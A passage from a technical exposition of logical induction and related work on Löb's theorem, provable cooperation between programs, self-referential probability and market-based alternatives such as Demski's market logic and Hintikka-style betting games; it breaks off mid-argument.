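4. An efficient trader therefore makes unlimited money at limited risk, which contradicts the criterion. So the price must settle.

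The one-share limit is essential because a trader counts as exploiting the market only if its possible losses are bounded. Without the limit, a trader might buy 10 shares before one rise, 100 before the next and then 1,000, so its possible losses would have no bound. Nobody has to know in advance which sentence's price will oscillate, or between which values, because the criterion covers a trader for every possible choice of sentence and values.

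The limits are also coherent. Suppose arithmetic proves that $A$ and $B$ are not both true, but the limits are 0.3 for $A$, 0.2 for $B$ and 0.6 for "$A$ or $B$". Once the deductive process has published the proof and the prices are close to their limits, a trader can sell a share in "$A$ or $B$" for about 60 cents and buy one share each in $A$ and $B$ for about 50 cents in total. What it owns and what it owes cancel out in every plausible world, so it can make about 10 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Demski's prior also has a coherent limit, but they consider the main attraction of logical induction to be how early its prices become reasonable.

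### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

A reasoner that priced every sentence at 0 until its proof appeared would give every theorem the right limit, but would never anticipate anything. A logical inductor has to do better. Suppose a program can write out a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3, \ldots$, taking time polynomial in $n$ to write the $n$th, and suppose that all of them are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

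$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction. Their example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although arithmetic cannot prove this in general. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each $\varphi_n$ is easy to write down and can be proved in arithmetic by running the program on $n$, but the proof might not appear until day $10^n$. For all large enough $n$, a logical inductor still gives $\varphi_n$ a price close to 1 by day $n$. They compare this to the way G. H. Hardy might start to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

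The theorem also covers deadlines earlier than day $n$. A program that can write $\varphi_n$ quickly can also write $\varphi_{n^2}$ quickly, so the theorem applies to the sequence $\varphi_1, \varphi_4, \varphi_9, \ldots$ too. For large enough $n$, the inductor therefore gives $\varphi_{n^2}$ a probability near 1 by day $n$, and the same is true with any other polynomial in place of $n^2$.

Provability induction does not help predict which of the three numbers the program outputs, since "the program outputs 0 on input $n$" may be true for some $n$ and false for others. But exactly one of the three claims is true for each $n$, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the claims' prices on day $n$ approaches 1. If the prices kept returning to, say, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, a trader could sell one share in each claim for a total of 110 cents and owe exactly 100 once the deductive process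 had shown which claim was true.

The same is true of any linear relation between truth values that a program can list efficiently. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a sum of 3, even if nobody can tell which three. If an error in a helper program always makes the main program output 0, the price of "the main program outputs 0 on input $n$" will eventually be at least the price of "the helper program fails on input $n$", apart from a gap that shrinks to zero. Unlike an agent that follows Good's rule, a logical inductor comes to respect a family of implications before anyone has proved the later ones.

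These relations still don't fully determine the prices. Prices of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for the three outputs sum to 1, as do three prices of 1/3.

### Digits that look random

A different theorem applies when a sequence has no pattern that the traders can find. The digits of π are the usual illustration, but a computer can calculate the $n$th digit in time polynomial in $n$. It can therefore list the true member of each pair "the $n$th digit is a 7" and "the $n$th digit is not a 7", and by provability induction the inductor will come to assign those true sentences probabilities near 1 by day $n$. The claim that a logical inductor should assign "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 0.10 is therefore not quite right as it stands.

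Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values soon become too large to write out in decimal. The sentence about the $n$th such digit is still short, but no known method could find the digit by day $n$.

To define "no pattern", they use weightings. A weighting gives each day $i$ a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, and it must be one that an efficient trader could compute from the prices so far. For example, it might pick out the even days, or the days when some price is high. Let $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)$ be 1 if $\varphi_i$ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if, for every such weighting,

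$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \leq n} w_i \, \mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i \leq n} w_i} = p.$$

In other words, nobody can efficiently pick out a part of the sequence where the sentences are true more often, or less often, than in the rest. The theorem is that $P_n(\varphi_n)$ then approaches $p$.

Suppose $p$ is 0.10 but the price keeps dropping to 0.08. A trader can buy whenever the price is below 0.09, holding at most one unsettled share at a time. The amounts it buys form a weighting, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay out. It pays less than 9 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average, so its profits grow without limit. Its orders again need smoothing to make them continuous. Provability induction is the special case where $p = 1$, since every sentence selected from a list of theorems is true.

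The price of 0.10 for the Ackermann digits depends on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians do not even know whether 7 makes up a tenth of the digits of π in the long run.

### What calibration means here

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it considers 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. For a logical inductor, take an efficiently listed sequence of sentences that arithmetic can decide, and consider the days when $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is between 0.79 and 0.81. If there are infinitely many such days and the proportion of true sentences among them settles down, it settles somewhere from 0.79 to 0.81. If it never settles, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (The formal version gives less weight to prices near the edges of the range.)

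Garrabrant and colleagues use an example to show why they cannot guarantee more. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 0.50. But each cluster, once complete, makes up about 90 per cent of the sequence so far, so the proportion of true sentences is above 90 per cent after a true cluster and below 10 per cent after a false one. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated on most days, even though its prices are sensible.

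A reasoner can also fake calibration. If its 80 per cent predictions come true too rarely, it can raise their success rate by pricing some sentences it is certain of at 0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias, the average difference between a sentence's price and its truth value. For any weighting of the kind used above, if the bias converges, it converges to 0. It always converges if a polynomial-time program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up.

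### Sentences that arithmetic leaves open

If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes φ, the limit $P_\infty(\varphi)$ is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share when it dropped below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. Since the deductive process never refutes φ, there would always be a plausible world where φ is true and all those shares pay out, so the trader would exploit the market. If the price rose towards 1, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares in the same way.

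This property, called non-dogmatism, applies only to the limit. A logical inductor can assign an open sentence probability 0 on any particular day, provided its probabilities for that sentence converge to a value above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting probability of a sentence that arithmetic does not refute is at least $C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$, where $\kappa(\varphi)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and $C$ is a positive constant. The bound is lower for more complicated sentences.

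The slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Each instance of this claim is provable, and so is the conjunction of the first $n$ instances, so the inductor's probability for each of these converges to 1. The inductor also learns to give each new instance a high probability. The general claim is true but unprovable, so by non-dogmatism its probability converges to a limit below 1. This violates Gaifman's condition, which would require that limit to be 1 as well. By the theorem of Sawin and Demski, no computable method with a coherent limit can satisfy the condition.

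### Learning from data

In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the universal semimeasure $M$ gives each finite binary string roughly the probability that a computer running a random program would produce output beginning with that string. Strings that short programs can produce therefore get more weight. $M$ predicts about as well as any computable method.

To compare a logical inductor with $M$, add atoms $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$ to the language, representing bits of data about which the axioms imply nothing. For a string σ, let $P_\infty(\sigma)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that the first bits are those in σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant $C$ such that, for every σ,

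$$P_\infty(\sigma) \geq C \cdot M(\sigma).$$

For instance, a short program can print 1s forever, so $M$ gives every unbroken run of 1s at least some fixed positive weight, and therefore so does $P_\infty$. Suppose this minimum is 0.01 for $P_\infty$. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities given to each successive 1, and $0.9^{44}$ is less than 0.01. So on a stream of 1s, $P_\infty$ can give the next 1 a probability below 0.9 at most 43 times.

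The reverse inequality fails, because some strings have far more weight under $P_\infty$ than under $M$. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sequences that encode complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which have positive total probability under $P_\infty$ but none under $M$. The comparison applies only to the prices a logical inductor approaches in the limit, not to its prices on any given day.

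### The limiting prices would fail the criterion

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, shows that a trader could exploit a market that offered the prices $P_\infty$ every day. This counts against the natural view of $P_\infty$ as the perfected beliefs of a logical inductor.

Exactly one of the $2^m$ sentences that specify the first $m$ bits of the data above is true, so their prices must add up to 1, and at least one must cost no more than $2^{-m}$. Each day the trader sells whatever it holds and spends a dollar on the next sentence in a list that covers $m = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and can never be more than a dollar down. After going through the sentences about the first ten bits, it has held at least 1,024 shares in one of them, which would yield a profit of 1,023 dollars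 if that sentence were true. The possible profit doubles with each further bit, so it has no upper limit. In a real logical inductor prices move, so the trader can't count on getting its dollar back.

The result shows that the criterion restricts how prices move as well as where they end up. It doesn't contradict the theorems about $P_\infty$, which concern prices that approach it. Diffractor takes the result to mean that the criterion is too strict, and suggests two ways to relax it. One is to ignore profits that arise only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other is to require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world, since this trader's net worth is minus one dollar most of the time, with occasional high peaks.

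A commenter on the post argues that the second change would not help. A trader could spend $2^{-n}$ dollars on the conjunction of the first $n$ sentences in a sequence, chosen so that the conjunction costs at most $2^{-n}$. It would buy at least one share each time, so its wealth would tend to infinity in a world where all the sentences are true. The commenter only sketches the proof.

### Guarantees without dates

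Garrabrant and colleagues say that their results hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". For the price of a single theorem, no program can calculate how long convergence will take. The results about sequences guarantee good prices from some day onwards, but they don't give the day.

These guarantees are hard to apply to any particular claim because they hold only in the limit. "The $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 7" is the hundredth sentence in the sequence about the $10^n$th digit. If that sequence is pseudorandom, the prices of its sentences approach 0.10, but perhaps only long after the hundredth. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that a sentence belongs to many sequences at once. For example, "the program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to one sequence that varies the input and another that varies the output, and both restrict its price. But all of these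 restrictions can start too late to affect the price of a given sentence.

"Logical Induction" opens with Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound, and with the question of how much this proof should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. None of the paper's theorems answers that question.

Defenders can point out that the construction limits how much money each trader can make, and so how often it can profit from the same kind of mistake. Such bounds on mistakes are common in machine learning theory. But a trader can be slow to act on mistakes. Suppose the proof of $\varphi_n$ appears on day $10^n$, and a trader holds at most one unsettled share. It buys $\varphi_1$ on day 1 and waits until day 10, then buys $\varphi_{10}$ and waits until day ten billion. By then it has completed only two bets, however badly the market priced the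 sentences in between. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that cleverer ones could profit faster, but do not calculate how much faster.

In the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a defender argues that the paper never claimed to solve every problem and is "a decent result by any realistic standard". A critic replies that an asymptotic result is encouraging only if methods that satisfy it usually perform well in finite time too. For example, a slow polynomial-time algorithm gives some hope of a practical one, but an exponential-time algorithm for a problem known to have no polynomial-time solution gives very little. The critic thinks logical induction is similar to the second case, except that the obstacle is computability and not just speed.

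The critic seems right about practical use. A faster program based on the same ideas might predict mathematics well, but the criterion would not guarantee this, because it allows any finite run of prices that are useless as predictions.

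## What a bounded reasoner can believe about its own reasoning

A reasoner that will keep thinking needs some view of how reliable its later conclusions will be. If it accepts only what it can prove, the natural view is "if I prove a claim, the claim is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a reasoner using Peano arithmetic can prove this about a claim only if it can prove the claim itself. A logical inductor can trust the probabilities it will assign later much more generally, but only approximately.

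### Löb's theorem

Let □φ be the sentence of arithmetic "some number encodes a proof of φ from the axioms of Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if Peano arithmetic proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then it proves } \varphi.$$

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved. If arithmetic could prove the seemingly safe statement "if arithmetic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true," it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. When φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that arithmetic is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

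The proof relies on arithmetic's ability to check proofs. If arithmetic proves φ, it also proves □φ, and it proves the general statement □φ → □□φ. It can also join proofs by modus ponens, so it proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Now suppose it proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's methods give a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
2. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, and so is □ψ. Joining these two gives a proof of φ. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
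3. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so arithmetic has proved ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, it concludes φ.

*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* considers a program that must decide whether to hand control to another program. The program AI(n) can take its winnings or double down by handing over control, which it does only if a theory PA(n) proves that the next program is safe. Each theory can rely on proofs in the weaker theories below it. AI(7) will therefore hand over to AI(6), which accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe. AI(7) will not hand over to a copy of itself, because PA(7) cannot infer "this program is safe" from "PA(7) proves that this program is safe". Each handover lowers the level, so the sequence ends at AI(0).

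### Evaluating self-reference world by world

The logic S4 has the axiom □φ → φ, so it cannot describe provability in Peano arithmetic. Provability logic, or GL, replaces that axiom with Löb's theorem:

$$\Box(\Box\varphi \to \varphi) \to \Box\varphi.$$

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the principles about □ that Peano arithmetic proves no matter which sentences φ, ψ and so on stand for.

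GL has Kripke models too. As before, □φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world accessible from it. The accessibility relation is transitive, and there is no infinite sequence of worlds in which each is accessible from the one before. No world is therefore accessible from itself, so □φ can be true at a world where φ is false.

These conditions make Löb's axiom true. Suppose □φ is false at $w$, so $w$ sees a world where φ is false. From there, keep moving to worlds where φ is false. The moves must end at some world $v$, where φ is false but is true at every world $v$ sees. Then □φ → φ is false at $v$. Since $w$ sees $v$, □(□φ → φ) is false at $w$, as the axiom requires.

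We can evaluate a self-referential sentence in worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □$A$ is true in a world exactly when $A$ is true in every lower-numbered world. Gödel's sentence $G$ is equivalent to ¬□$G$, "this sentence has no proof". World 0 has no lower-numbered worlds, so □$G$ is trivially true there and $G$ is false. Because $G$ is false in world 0, □$G$ is false in every later world and $G$ is true.

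For sentences like $G$, which use only provability and logical words, these worlds determine both provability and truth. Arithmetic proves such a sentence if it is true at every world. Assuming arithmetic proves only truths, the sentence is actually true if it is true from some world onwards. $G$ is therefore true but unprovable.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues used provability logic to work out how programs would play the Prisoner's Dilemma if they could read each other's code. In Critch's version of the game, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The program FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and the program DefectBot always defects.

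| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | false | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to "arithmetic proves that FairBot cooperates". The second statement is trivially true at world 0, so the first is true there too. This makes the second statement true at world 1, and so on. Arithmetic therefore proves that FairBot cooperates, and both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem gives the same result directly. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got this wrong at first or gave an invalid argument, mostly because they expected each program to wait forever for the other.

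FairBot defects against DefectBot, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because the statement is false at world 0. The 2014 work also includes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that PrudentBot has to check the opponent's play against DefectBot in a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Adding that axiom amounts to ignoring world 0 in the table.

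### Proofs with a length limit

FairBot searches through proofs of every length, so it may never stop. Critch therefore considers FairBot$_k$, which searches only proofs of up to $k$ characters. The notation $\Box_k\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters.

For any fixed $k$ and φ, arithmetic proves $\Box_k\varphi \to \varphi$ by checking every candidate proof of up to $k$ characters. If one of them proves φ, then φ follows. If none does, $\Box_k\varphi$ is false and the conditional is trivially true. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with $k$, so this check can be far longer than the proofs being checked.

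Löb's obstacle returns when a reasoner wants a single proof that covers every $k$. Critch's bounded version of the theorem concerns a claim $\varphi(k)$ that depends on the limit. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, if the system proves

$$\Box_k\varphi(k) \to \varphi(k) \quad \text{for every } k > k_1,$$

then there is some $k_2$ such that $\varphi(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols for every $k > k_2$. A reasoner therefore cannot prove in general that its short proofs of these claims are reliable, unless short proofs of the claims exist for all large $k$ anyway. If $\varphi(k)$ says that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself, the condition holds, since each copy would find the proof and cooperate. Two copies of FairBot$_k$ therefore cooperate when $k$ is large enough.

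Critch's proof follows Löb's, but keeps count of symbols. Writing down $k$ takes about $\log k$ symbols, and the limit must leave room for the system to verify its own proofs. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI Safety* that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version in Lean, a program that checks proofs, for Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the players' moves. Critch had assumed that verifying a proof inside the system takes a proof of proportional length, but they show that a polynomial bound on that length is enough. Their theorem does not specify how large $k_2$ is. Levine lists as open the related question of how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion must be than the proof of his assumption.

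Proving that a search will fail can be harder than proving that it will succeed. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches the proofs of at most $k$ symbols for one showing that it will defect against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so a system that proves only true statements has none. The program therefore defects, but the system cannot prove this in $k$ symbols or fewer.

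For each $n$, the system can also prove a bounded form of its own consistency, namely that no proof of up to $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least $n^\varepsilon$ symbols for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether about $n$ symbols are enough, and until this is settled, the outcomes of some games remain unknown. For example, one opponent defects if its own $k$-symbol search succeeds and otherwise cooperates. Its search always fails against FairBot$_k$, but FairBot$_k$ will cooperate only if it can prove this failure within $k$ symbols.

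### A probability distribution that describes itself

Tarski's theorem prevents arithmetic from defining its own truth. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a probability distribution can come very close to describing itself, a result that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They add a symbol ℙ to the language to stand for the distribution's own probabilities. Their reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

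$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\bigl(a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b\bigr) = 1.$$

They proved with a fixed-point theorem that a coherent distribution with this property exists. To see how it avoids paradox, let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when $\mathbb{P}(\lambda) < 0.5$.

- If $P(\lambda)$ were below 0.5, the distribution would be certain that $\mathbb{P}(\lambda) < 0.5$. It would therefore be certain of λ, so $P(\lambda)$ would be 1.
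- If $P(\lambda)$ were above 0.5, the distribution would be certain that $\mathbb{P}(\lambda) > 0.5$. It would therefore be certain that λ is false, so $P(\lambda)$ would be 0.

So $P(\lambda)$ is exactly 0.5. The distribution assigns probability 1 to $\mathbb{P}(\lambda)$ lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of 0.5. But it cannot assign probability 1 to $\mathbb{P}(\lambda)$ being exactly 0.5, because λ would then have probability 0. It assigns probability 0.5 to $\mathbb{P}(\lambda)$ being below 0.5 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than any positive fraction.

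A bounded reasoner cannot use this distribution directly because the proof does not show how to find it, and no program can compute coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes another approach, based on Kripke's theory of truth, in which a sentence can be neither true nor false. It states introspection using a truth predicate. Roughly, if it is true that φ has at least a certain probability, then the probability that this is true is 1.

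### A logical inductor's beliefs about its prices

Arithmetic can express claims about a logical inductor's prices, such as "the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is between 0.6 and 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any efficiently listed sequence $\varphi_n$, the inductor learns to price these claims accurately on day $n$. The claim's price is near 1 when the price of $\varphi_n$ is inside the range by more than a margin $\delta_n$, and near 0 when it is outside by more than $\delta_n$. The margin can shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, but the theorem guarantees nothing when the price of $\varphi_n$ is within $\delta_n$ of either end of the range.

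The inductor also assigns a sensible price to the paradoxical sentence $\chi_n$, which is true exactly when its price on day $n$ is below 0.50. That price approaches 0.50, because an efficient trader could profit if the price kept returning to, say, 0.45 or 0.55. Each day's price is still a definite number, so each $\chi_n$ is either true or false, but the price gets so close to 0.50 that efficient traders cannot exploit the difference. If the threshold is 0.80, the price approaches 0.80, and the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80 per cent infinitely often.

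Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the inductor does not expect its later prices to be higher or lower than its present ones. Let $f(n)$ be a later day, which can be as remote as $10^n$, and let $\mathbb{E}_n$ be the average value that day $n$'s prices imply for an uncertain quantity. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\bigr) \to 0.$$

For example, if the inductor assigns equal probability to its later price being 0.90 or 0.30, its present price should be about 0.60. If the present price were regularly lower than the expected later price, a trader could buy now and sell later.

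The self-trust theorem shows, roughly, that the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later price for φ being above $p$, is at least about $p$. For example, even if the inductor currently considers φ unlikely, it gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95 conditional on later being more than 95 per cent confident in φ.

Taken literally, this fails for paradoxical sentences. Suppose $\varphi_n$ says that its own price on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.50. On the supposition that the price will be 0.50 or more, $\varphi_n$ is false and should get a probability near 0, not 0.50. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold. Let $I_n$ be 0 if the later price is at most $p$ and 1 if it is above $p + \delta_n$, with a steady rise in between. Writing $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ for 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem states that

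$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n) \cdot I_n\bigr) \geq p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(I_n)$$

apart from an error that shrinks to zero. If the inductor supposes that the later price of the paradoxical sentence will be exactly 0.50, it gives the sentence a very low probability. If it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 0.50, the probability is about 0.50.

### What prices allow and proofs do not

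An inductor also learns to trust Peano arithmetic. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "no proof in Peano arithmetic of up to $f(n)$ symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive on its own, because a program could assume every theory consistent until it found a contradiction. But the inductor also learns to distrust the theories in any efficiently listed sequence of inconsistent theories, even if their shortest contradictions are extremely long.

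| | Proofs in Peano arithmetic | Prices of a logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Later conclusions | proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ | trusts later prices, with a gradual threshold |
| Its own present state | can verify any proof it has, but cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable | knows its prices except within a shrinking margin |
| Consistency of arithmetic | provable up to any fixed length, but not in general | price approaches 1 for any computable length, but stays below 1 in general |
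| When this applies | once the proof is complete | from some unknown day onwards |

The inductor avoids Löb's obstacle because it doesn't use its trust as a premise in a proof. If Peano arithmetic proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every φ, including contradictions. A logical inductor that trusts a bad later price only makes a mistake, and the criterion allows many mistakes. This also makes the trust weaker. An inductor in AI(7)'s place might not yet trust its later prices when it has to decide whether to hand over to a copy of itself. Even if it did, it would still need a rule for turning that trust into a decision, and *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* left open what the rule should be for probabilistic agents that can modify themselves.

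## Proposals that change or replace logical induction

The guarantees of logical induction depend on several design choices. It values a trader's shares using worlds that obey classical logic, relies on a theorem prover to determine when a bet pays, uses a market to turn bets into probabilities, and assigns those probabilities to sentences. Other researchers have proposed alternatives to all four choices.

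### Markets without classical logic

Demski argues in *Market Logic I* (2025) that logical induction gives no reason to favour classical logic, because it already assumes classical logic. Its plausible worlds follow classical truth tables, and without these the trader in φ and $\neg\neg\varphi$ would not be guaranteed a profit.

An earlier draft of the theory had an exchange rule with the same effect. Anyone who held a share in $S$ and a share in "not $S$" could swap the pair for a dollar. If $S$ costs 50 cents and "not $S$" costs 45, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and swap them for a dollar. Traders will keep doing this until the two prices sum to a dollar. The law that the probabilities of $S$ and "not $S$" sum to 1 therefore comes from the exchange rule. Someone who doubted that $S$ must be true or false would have no reason to offer the exchange.

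Demski reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, the logic of Kripke's stages. In this version, the prices of $S$ and "not $S$" need not sum to 1, but they become classical probabilities if we suppose that "$S$ or not $S$" is true. For instance, if the prices of $S$, "not $S$" and "$S$ or not $S$" are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, supposing that the last is true raises the first two to 0.60 and 0.40. Demski gives neither the construction nor the proof, so it is unclear which theorems of logical induction still hold.

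Without the exchange rule, someone could pay for an answer to an open question by handing out shares in both $S$ and "not $S$", each worth a dollar if somebody proves its sentence. Under the classical rule, anyone with one share of each could exchange the pair for a dollar at once without proving anything.

Demski's own approach is to describe a market without assuming any logic and then see which logic fits it. The goods can be anything with a price between 0 and 1. As in logical induction, the market-maker sees the day's orders before it sets the prices. It chooses prices at which buyers and sellers balance, so it takes no risk. Suppose Alice wants to invest 70 cents in a good $G$, and Bob wants to bet 30 cents against it. At a price of 0.70, Alice buys one share. Bob sells a share he does not own and receives 70 cents. Together with his 30 cents, this gives him the full dollar he would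 need to buy the share back if the price rose to 1. If the price falls to 0.50, Bob has gained 20 cents and Alice has lost 20.

In *Market Logic II* (2025), Demski matches contracts in this market with logical connectives. One good implies another if the second is never worth less than the first, so an owner of the first never loses by trading it for the second. Bob's position, a dollar minus a share in $G$, serves as "not $G$". One version of "or" pays the value of whichever good is worth more, and the other pays the sum of their values, up to a dollar. One version of "and" pays the value of whichever good is worth less, and the other pays the amount, if any, by which the sum exceeds a dollar.

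| Contract | $G$ worth 0 | $G$ worth 0.30 | $G$ worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not $G$ | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| $G$ or not $G$ (higher value) | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| $G$ or not $G$ (capped sum) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $G$ and not $G$ (lower value) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $G$ and not $G$ (excess over a dollar) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $G$ or $G$ (capped sum) | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

These are the formulas of a many-valued logic that Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the 1920s. They agree with classical logic when every good is worth 0 or 1. When $G$ is worth something in between, only one version of "or" makes "$G$ or not $G$" worth 1, and that version also makes "$G$ or $G$" worth more than $G$. The logic is not intuitionistic either, because "not not $G$" is always worth as much as $G$.

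For the digits of π, this departure from classical logic is mostly temporary. Holders choose when to redeem their contracts, so if a calculation will eventually fix the value of "the digit is a 7" at 0 or 1, anyone with a contract worth the higher of that claim and its negation can wait and collect a dollar. The departure lasts only for goods whose value is never settled. Demski suggests reading the logic as a logic of vague ideas that nobody has yet made precise, though he accepts that this may not persuade people who think every meaningful statement is true or false.

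He also acknowledges that limiting prices to between 0 and 1 is an assumption. It matters because the formula for "not" comes directly from the dollar that Bob has to set aside. The posts are a sketch, with no algorithm and no counterpart to the theorems about learning. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, doubt that the usual notions of bets and Dutch books are much use outside classical logic, and propose two new ways to understand Dutch books there. For example, if a ticket pays a dollar when $S$ is true, somebody has to decide what it pays when $S$ is neither true nor false, and that decision already favours one logic over another.

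### Paying for winning moves instead of proofs

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, keep logical induction's market but object to letting a formal theory decide which bets pay. They think an account of reasoning should explain why anyone trusts a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and ideally the explanation would be that traders who rely on it make money. They also object that logical induction makes no special use of the link between a general claim and its instances.

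Bets on simple claims can be settled without a theorem prover. A ticket on "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" can pay when somebody finds such a number. A ticket on Goldbach's conjecture can pay a dollar immediately, and the holder must return it if a counterexample turns up. Neither method works for the twin prime conjecture, because no finite search could confirm or refute it.

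The holder of a false claim could profit if instead paid each day according to whether the claim is true of the numbers up to $t$, with $t$ growing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. The claim is false, but it is always true among the numbers up to $t$, because $t$ is at least as large as all of them, so the holder would be a dollar ahead every day.

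Their alternative is a game, adapted from Hintikka, between the holder of a share and an opponent who bets against it. At each "for every", the opponent chooses a finite set of numbers, and the claim now has to be true of all of them. At each "there is", the holder chooses a finite set, and the claim has to be true of at least one. For the twin prime conjecture, "for every $m$ there is a pair of primes above $m$ that differ by two", a game might go as follows:

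1. The opponent chooses 100 for $m$. The share is now a bet that there is such a pair above 100.
2. The holder chooses the pair starting at 101. The share is now a bet that 101 and 103 are both prime.
3. A computer checks this and the holder receives a dollar.

If the conjecture is true, a holder can win every game by searching upwards from $m$ until a pair appears, even if nobody can prove that the search always ends. If the conjecture is false, an opponent who chooses a large enough $m$ always wins.

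Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh define a market in which programs trade these shares and play the games. Their main theorem is that a sentence's price approaches 1 if some program can win every game as the holder, and approaches 0 if some program can win every game as the opponent. They present this as a constructive notion of truth, because a sentence might be true without any program being able to win with it.

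However, the theorem cannot be correct as stated. Sawin and Demski's self-referential sentence φ says that its own price falls below 0.01 on infinitely many days, so it has the same form as the twin prime conjecture.

- If φ is true, then whatever day the opponent chooses, a holder can win by running the market's program until it reaches a later day with a price below 0.01. By the theorem, the price approaches 1, so it is below 0.01 on only finitely many days, and φ is false.
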